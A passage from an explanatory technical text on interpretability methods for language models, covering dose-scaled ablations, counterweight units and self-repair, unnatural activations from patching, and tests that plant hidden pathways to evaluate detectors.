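| +½ | half the difference between the classes | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | no difference between the classes | 3 | 3 |
| −½ | half the difference, reversed | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | the opposite class's value | 1 | 5 |

Any replacement value can be expressed as a dose on this scale. Zeroing this neuron gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which reverses and exaggerates the signal, and +1.5 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Replacing activations with the mean over a balanced set gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair but a large one for a pair whose activations are close together. For example, if the mean is 3 and the pair's activations are 3.6 and 3.2, the dose on the first statement is (3 − 3.4) ÷ 0.2 = −2. Resampling from similar statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the random statement's class.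 Uneven doses may therefore cause some of the noise in earlier studies.

### Measuring a later unit at each dose

Intervening on the core alone gives the total effect but doesn't show what a particular later unit contributes. To measure that contribution, Ahmad and colleagues used a nested intervention. They held the core at a dose and replaced the later unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement at the same dose. The resulting fall in the margin, E, is the later unit's contribution. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

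```
function contribution(x, partner, core, later, dose):
    a = run(x)[core]
    b = run(partner)[core]
    middle = (a + b) / 2
    shift  = dose * (a - b) / 2

    other  = run(partner, write = { core: middle - shift })
    before = run(x, write = { core: middle + shift })
    after  = run(x, write = { core: middle + shift,
                              later: other[later] })
    return before.margin - after.margin
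```

We can apply this to the example network with a1 as the core, r as the later unit and the contrast input as the partner. The activation of a1 is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input, so at dose λ it is 1 + λ on the clean input. Unit r is then ReLU(1 + λ + 2 − 2) = 1 + λ for any dose between −1 and 1. On the contrast input, r is zero throughout this range. Replacing r with zero raises the margin by 1 + λ, so

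E = −1 − λ

Unit r contributes −2 at the clean dose, −1 at the neutral dose and 0 at the opposite dose. This rise of 2 is the pairwise interaction between a1 and r, measured at several strengths instead of one.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that later units in language models follow a line of the same form:

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the class, and the slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. For r, both are −1. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, whose contribution falls along with the core's signal. Each unit has one slope for both classes and a separate "own" value for each class.

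### The core neurons

To find candidates, Ahmad and colleagues looked for output vectors that strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They chose them from the weights before running any interventions, then looked for neurons that reliably supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. This gave one core neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. They moved the core to dose −1 and measured the margin, added up over the true and false statements:

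| Model | Core neurons | Clean margin | Margin at dose −1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe these percentages as the core's share of the verdict. The effect is large for one or two neurons, but a dose of −1 both removes their signal and inserts evidence for the wrong verdict. Swapping every activation in the network would reverse the verdict, taking Llama's margin from 7.78 to −7.78, a fall of 15.56. Llama's core neuron accounts for 4.11 of that fall, or about 26%.

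### How well the line fits

The selection left 81 later "directions" that the core can influence. Of these, 54 are MLP neurons, and the rest are parts of attention heads or weighted combinations of units. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each one at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81, after correction for the number of tests. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

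The clearest counterweights, one from each model, show how well the line can work. The "own" values and contributions below are for true statements:

| Model | Own | Slope | Contribution at +1: line, measured | Contribution at −1: line, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04, −0.04 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.33 | −0.73 | −1.06, −1.42 | 0.40, 0.47 |
| Qwen | −1.78 | −1.16 | −2.94, −2.86 | −0.62, −0.50 |
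| Mistral | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.80, −0.77 | −0.01, 0.02 |

All four push against the right verdict in the unmodified model. At dose −1, Gemma's neuron pushes towards the right verdict, while the core pushes towards the wrong one.

After fixing the lines, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions at doses of +½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by 9% of each direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Any smooth curve should do fairly well here, however, because these doses lie between ones already used in the fit. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error. The response is therefore smooth and slightly curved, and a straight line is a useful approximation. Below −1, where the core's activation goes past its value on the opposite statement, most responses level off.

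The measurements are averages over hundreds of pairs, so, like any averaged response curve, they could hide abrupt changes on individual pairs.

The weights are separate evidence that the slopes reflect how the network is built. A later unit should respond strongly to the core if its incoming weights align closely with the core's output vector. This alignment predicted the ranking of the slopes by size, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative, and it predicted the later unit's contribution in the clean run about as well as it predicted the size ranking.

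### The name-copying heads

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name task, where researchers had first reported backup heads. They used two of the main name-copying heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. The original study had labelled five of these seven as backups. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the token that the model is about to predict.

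The response of one of the other three heads fell and then rose. That head depends on the core largely through the suppressing head, which was free to change. When Ahmad and colleagues moved the suppressing head along with the core, a straight line explained 97% of the variation in the response, up from 41%. A later unit's response curve can therefore depend on which other units are free to respond.

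### Opposition before the ablation

The four counterweights in the table already oppose the verdict in the clean run, which is the strongest evidence that compensation is present before an ablation. No separate mechanism has to activate for their contributions to rise when the core's signal falls. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same neurons behave the same way in the base versions of the models, so instruction tuning didn't create the effect.

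Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition between whole layers in ordinary runs. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 in the affected part of the network, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. Layers further apart didn't show this pattern.

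Patrawala and colleagues then applied gains from 0 to 2 to one layer's contribution before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition rose almost in proportion to the gain. At a gain of 0, the similarity became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, so the next layer was writing partly in the direction of the missing contribution. They caution that such a large change may trigger a separate mechanism. They also found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, a model with well-documented self-repair, so this opposition can't be the only source of compensation.

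A negative slope doesn't always mean that a unit opposes the verdict. The fitted line for one neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an "own" value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, which gives a contribution of 0.095 − 0.093 = 0.002 in the clean run and 0.095 + 0.093 = 0.188 at dose −1. Ahmad and colleagues class this neuron as a counterweight, but it behaves much like a backup in the older sense, because it does almost nothing in the clean run and supports the answer when the core fails. According to the line, its contribution grows steadily as soon as the core's signal starts to fall, rather than only after the signal disappears.

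### What remains of the older account

The law doesn't rule out units that respond only after a large loss. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a slope near zero in the clean model could still become active under ablation. Their selection would also miss any compensating unit whose output vector isn't clearly connected to words about truth. Apart from the ten GPT-2 heads, their evidence comes from one kind of question, at one token, with the core kept within the range of its activations on the two statements.

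*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of single units in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes a primary set of components, then ranks the others by how much the effect of ablating each one has grown. This recovered the known backup heads in the name task, and the study reports further tests on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. This method and the nested intervention both measure interactions, so the two accounts are compatible. The dose scale also shows the shape of the response, which distinguishes a gradual change from a switch.

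Normalisation also remains a cause of self-repair when researchers delete components. Ahmad and colleagues, who substitute one activation for another instead, calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the changes in three of their clearest counterweights. Normalisation multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support. But substitution need not shorten the residual stream as deletion does, so they still recommend checking the normalisation denominator in deletion experiments.

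### Testing for compensation

An experimenter should report both the direct and total effects, measured once with the normalisation denominator free to change and once with it frozen. The difference between the direct and total effects is the compensation. To find where the compensation came from, the experimenter can calculate how much each later component's direct contribution changed.

The next step is to repeat the intervention at several strengths. Doses of +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1 are a reasonable set if the inputs come in pairs with opposite answers, as are gains such as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for a single input. At each setting, the experimenter should measure the output and the contributions of the later units that seem to compensate, with random units from the same layers as a control.

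If a later unit's contribution changes as soon as the hidden unit's signal weakens, the later unit was already responding to that signal in the normal network. If its contribution in the normal network is also negative, it was already opposing the answer. If its contribution stays flat at first and rises only when the signal weakens further, this suggests a backup with a threshold. Deleting the hidden unit would look the same in all of these cases, so a single deletion supports only the claim that the output survived the loss of that unit.

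## Activations the network never produces

Training adjusts a network's later layers only for the activations that the training inputs produce. An intervention can create an activation, or a combination of activations, that no real input produces, and training doesn't determine how the later layers respond to it. This is a distribution shift, a change in the kind of data a model has to handle, but it happens inside the network while the input stays ordinary.

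### A value outside the natural range

Suppose that the example network has one more unit, q, in the same layer as r:

q = ReLU(a1 − 3)

m = a1 + a2 − r + c − 3 − 2q

Suppose also that a1 never exceeds 3 on ordinary inputs. Unit q then outputs zero on all of them, and the network gives the same margins as before. Changing q's output weight from −2 to any other value wouldn't change the error on any training input. Training can't correct the weight, because its gradient is proportional to q's activation, which is always zero.

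A gain sweep of a1 on the clean input gives:

| Gain of a1 | a1 | r | q | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

Doubling a1's signal lowers the margin from 2 to 0, and any higher gain makes the second answer win. In these altered runs, a strong signal from a1 counts against the first answer. This reversal never occurs on an ordinary input, though an experimenter might mistake it for part of the network's normal behavior.

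### Ordinary values in an unnatural combination

An intervention can also create a combination of activations that the network never produces, even when each activation is within its usual range. Suppose that a1 and a2 each range from 0 to 3 but never differ by more than 1 on the same input. Ablating a1 on the clean input leaves a1 = 0 and a2 = 2, which are both in range but differ by 2. A later unit that computed ReLU(a2 − a1 − 1) would output 0 on every ordinary input but 1 after this ablation.

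Checking a1's range would not reveal this problem, and replacing a1's value with a mean, resampled or optimal value only partly fixes it. The new value may be plausible for a1, but the other units still have their values for the original input.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching can hardly avoid producing unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 5 centred on the origin. One input gives (5, 0) and another gives (0, 5). Patching the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the origin and so outside the disc. Patching is guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values the units take separately. For a convex set, which has no holes or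 dents, this means a box with sides parallel to the axes. If some combinations never occur naturally, enough patches will eventually produce one.

### How often interventions leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues also looked for this divergence in three common methods. The first adds the difference between two groups' average vectors, and the second replaces a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn directions such that swapping the values along them between two inputs produces the intended answer. The researchers tested the first two methods in Llama 3 8B Instruct and the third in another Llama-based model, with 7 billion parameters.

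Grant and colleagues compared the altered vectors with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of vectors would have to move, on average, to match the other. For all three methods, the altered vectors were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other. None of these methods depends on extreme values, but Grant and colleagues point out that some published experiments multiply features by as much as 15. They conclude that divergence is common enough to need checking, but not that the methods' findings are wrong.

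### When it is harmless and when it misleads

An unnatural activation is harmless if what is unnatural about it makes no difference downstream. Suppose an intervention adds a vector v to a layer's activations h, and the next layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the next layer receives the same input as it would without the intervention. In the original example network, without q, a gain of 10 is also harmless in this sense. It raises a1 to 20, but r rises with it and the margin stays at 2. That run could still mislead an experimenter who used it to study r, because r's activation of 20 is as unnatural as a1's.

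The misleading cases involve hidden pathways, which is Grant and colleagues' term for units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output under an intervention. In their example, a network with three ReLU units assigns an input to class A if the units' total is positive. There are two natural inputs in each class, A and B. Adding the difference between the class averages successfully moves both B inputs into class A. For one of them, the positive total comes from a unit that is also active on a natural A input. For the other, it comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural inputs.

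If we move either altered vector to the nearest point between the two natural A vectors, the total falls to zero and the input no longer counts as class A, even though that point is the average of the two A vectors.

The stray activation can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, whose score depends partly on the context. When the context adds little to that score, the intervention seems to work. When it adds 0.9, the altered network chooses C, although 0.9 would not be enough to make it do so in a natural run. An effect measured on one type of prompt may therefore not hold for another.

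Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what is being claimed. Someone who wants to steer the extended example network can correctly say that a gain above 2 on a1 makes the network prefer the second answer, but they would be wrong to say that it normally uses a1 to reject the first answer.

### The proposed remedy

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search for a direction to keep altered vectors close to natural ones. For each intervention, they average natural vectors that have the properties the altered vector is supposed to have. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, grows as the altered vector moves away from that average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the share of interventions that produced the intended answer.

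Another version of the penalty applies only to the directions under study. In a test on artificial data with ten classes, training on this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes that the search had not used.

The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty is also of little use in a gain experiment, which has no direction to learn because the experimenter has already chosen the unit and can adjust only the gain.

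### The dormant-pathway construction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can create an effect from two parts that have none in normal runs. One part is disconnected, meaning it differs between inputs but nothing downstream depends on it. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but hardly varies between inputs. Patching along the sum of the two uses the difference in the disconnected part to move the dormant part.

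Their smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2 × h2 + h3

The output y always equals x, and only h3 carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x = 5 along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. Their sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2. The hidden activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 instead would have given the same output.

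Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find directions that encode which of the two names comes first, and patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders:

| What they patched after or in layer 8 | Fall in the margin, as a share of the clean margin |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% |
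| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All the MLP activations | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminates most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and looking at more than a direction's effect on the answer when checking its role.

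### The dispute over how often it happens

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions are disconnected. If an earlier component passes a feature to a later one through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them is likely to contain both parts needed for such a direction, even if the layer has no role in the task. They found an effective direction even after replacing an MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the search can succeed without a learned mechanism.

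Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test of removing the disconnected part also flags h3, the genuine unit in the small network. The output weights would cancel part of a change in h3 alone, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the change's effect. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. A large drop in this test therefore does not show that a unit or direction has no natural role.

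Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But patching along it removed almost half of the margin, which is a substantial effect for one component. They also object that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so it could have fitted only that pair. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

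The two sides later came closer to agreeing. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). In it, they still argue that the effect should be common, but add that it seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### What carries over to single units

Patching one unit can't combine a disconnected part from one unit with a dormant part from another, because the change reaches later layers only through the patched unit's own outgoing weights. The argument that the effect should be common also doesn't apply to single units, because it relies on a search through infinitely many directions, while the list of units is fixed.

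However, a pair of units that normally cancel can have the same effect. Define p = h1 + h2 and s = h1 − h2. Since 2 × h2 = p − s, the small network's output is also

y = p − s + h3

On every input, p and s both equal x, so they cancel. If p and s were the network's actual units, patching p alone from x = 5 into x = 1 would give 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and the experimenter might conclude that p carries the input to the output. Grant and colleagues describe a similar pair. Like Makelov and colleagues, they think exact cancellation is unlikely in trained models. But partial cancellation does occur, as in the MLP neurons that erase part of an earlier component's signal.

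### Planting a pathway to test the detectors

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding such pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

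Each planted unit works much like q. It takes a weighted sum of a later MLP block's inputs and passes it through a ReLU, with a threshold slightly above the highest value that the sum reaches on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, but it fires if an intervention pushes the sum past the threshold. The planted signals took four forms:

- Silent: the new units write to the residual stream themselves.
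- Hijacked: the signal goes into one existing neuron that has a strong effect on the margin.
- Distributed: the signal goes into 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: the signal goes into 128 existing neurons, each of which Liu and Chen limit to its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, including whole-vector patches, mean differences and directions found by DAS. When an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathways and repeated the intervention. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

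One way to detect such cases is to measure how far the altered vector is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the mean and labels it "pernicious" if the patch also changed the difference between two scores by at least 10%. Any patch that reverses the preferred answer changes that difference by more than 100%, so the 10% condition can't separate right from wrong mechanisms among these patches.

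Liu and Chen compared several detectors by their AUC at telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks:

| Detector | First three forms | In-range form |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural vector | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Unusual activity in later MLP layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
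| Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity to the nearest natural pattern, then limiting it | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural vector was worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones in every model, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural vectors. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the vector can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Distance also doesn't measure whether the rest of the network responds to what is unnatural about a vector.

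### Limiting later units to their natural ranges

The more successful test repeats the intervention with limits on the later units. For each later MLP neuron, Liu and Chen recorded its activations on natural prompts that led to the same answer as the altered run. They took the range from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile. During the repeated run, any activation above the range became the upper limit and any activation below it became the lower limit, layer by layer. They then calculated

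score = margin lost through the limits ÷ typical natural margin

where the margin is in favour of the answer that the altered run gave, and the score is zero if the limits don't reduce it. Suppose that an intervention produces a margin of 3 for the new answer, the limits reduce this to 1, and a typical natural margin is 4. The score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

Switching off only the later neurons that are almost never active on natural prompts was much less reliable. It worked for the silent form, but its AUC was 0.51 to 0.77 when the planted signal used existing neurons, which are active on many natural prompts.

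The in-range form remains unsolved. Limiting each neuron's activity can't remove a signal that keeps every neuron within its limits. First moving the later activity to the nearest natural pattern raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the pronoun task, the AUC reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

Searches also tend to find hidden pathways when they exist. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with any of the first three forms, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, but also slightly lowered the success rate. Choosing the unit with the largest effect at an extreme gain is a simpler search, and could favour units that happen to activate such a pathway.

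### Rates in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the limits to the same models without planted pathways. For ordinary methods, including whole-vector patches, mean differences and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions lost more than one typical natural margin for every model and task.

They also made DAS search outside the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still produced 2,232 successes after they excluded the direction DAS had originally found and the main direction of variation. None depended on later neurons leaving their ranges. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a success in an unexpected direction often reflects a genuine signal spread over many directions.

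The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task in the same kind of search depended on out-of-range activity. All of these came from interventions at the last token that pushed normally active neurons past their usual values. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because no planted pathway exists to confirm the mechanism and because later layers may compensate when the limits take effect.

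Despite their low rates, unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia could contain many unnatural combinations that the test would miss. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected between 80% and 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes for the first three forms, but at most 2.6% for the in-range form. The interventions also changed whole vectors or directions in the residual stream, so the rates don't directly apply to a large gain on one unit.

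### Checks for a gain experiment

The simplest check is to plot the unit's natural range beside the response curve. The experimenter records the unit's activation on many ordinary inputs, including ones unrelated to the behaviour under study, and converts the range into gains. For a positive activation a(x), these run from

lowest natural value ÷ a(x) to highest natural value ÷ a(x)

If the network produces values of a1 from 0 to 3, then on the clean input, where a1 is 2, gains from 0 to 1.5 keep it within that range. On an input where a1 is 1, gains from 0 to 3 do. The same gain can be within range on some prompts and outside it on others, so each prompt's curve should show its own range. In the extended example network, the curve is flat up to a gain of 1.5, and the entire reversal occurs at higher gains.

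An effect that appears between gains of 0.8 and 1.2 is generally better evidence about normal operation than one that appears only at a gain of 5. But Liu and Chen's results show that keeping activations close to natural ones does not guarantee that an effect reflects normal operation, and a small change in gain can also miss an effect that starts only at a lower gain. It is best to report results for small changes separately from those for ablation and strong amplification.

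The experimenter can also look for natural inputs on which the unit reaches the same value. If a gain of 1.5 raises an activation from 2 to 3, the experimenter can compare the altered run with inputs where the activation is about 3 without any intervention. The outputs aren't directly comparable, because the rest of the input differs too, but the activity of later units is. If a later unit fires in the altered run but in none of the natural ones, it may be part of a hidden pathway. If no natural input produces the value, the result is evidence about how to steer the network, not about how it normally works.

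The last check is to repeat the intervention with the later units limited to their natural ranges:

```
function compare_with_limits(x, unit, g, limits):
    clean   = run(x)
    changes = { unit: g * clean[unit] }
    free    = run(x, write = changes)
    limited = run(x, write = changes, keep_within = limits)
    return free.margin, limited.margin
```

`limits` holds the lowest and highest natural value of each later unit, and `keep_within` applies them as the pass reaches each unit. If the two margins differ at g = 1, the limits are too narrow. In the extended example network, both limits for q are 0. Suppose r ranges from 0 to 4. At a gain of 2 on a1, the limits leave r at 4 but lower q from 1 to 0. The margin returns from 0 to 4 + 2 − 4 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the whole change came from q.

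The limits can also interfere with normal compensation. If r's maximum on ordinary inputs had been 3, the same check would have reduced r from 4 to 3 and raised the margin to 3, above its value in the clean run. The experimenter should therefore also apply the limits to one later unit at a time, to see which one accounts for the difference.
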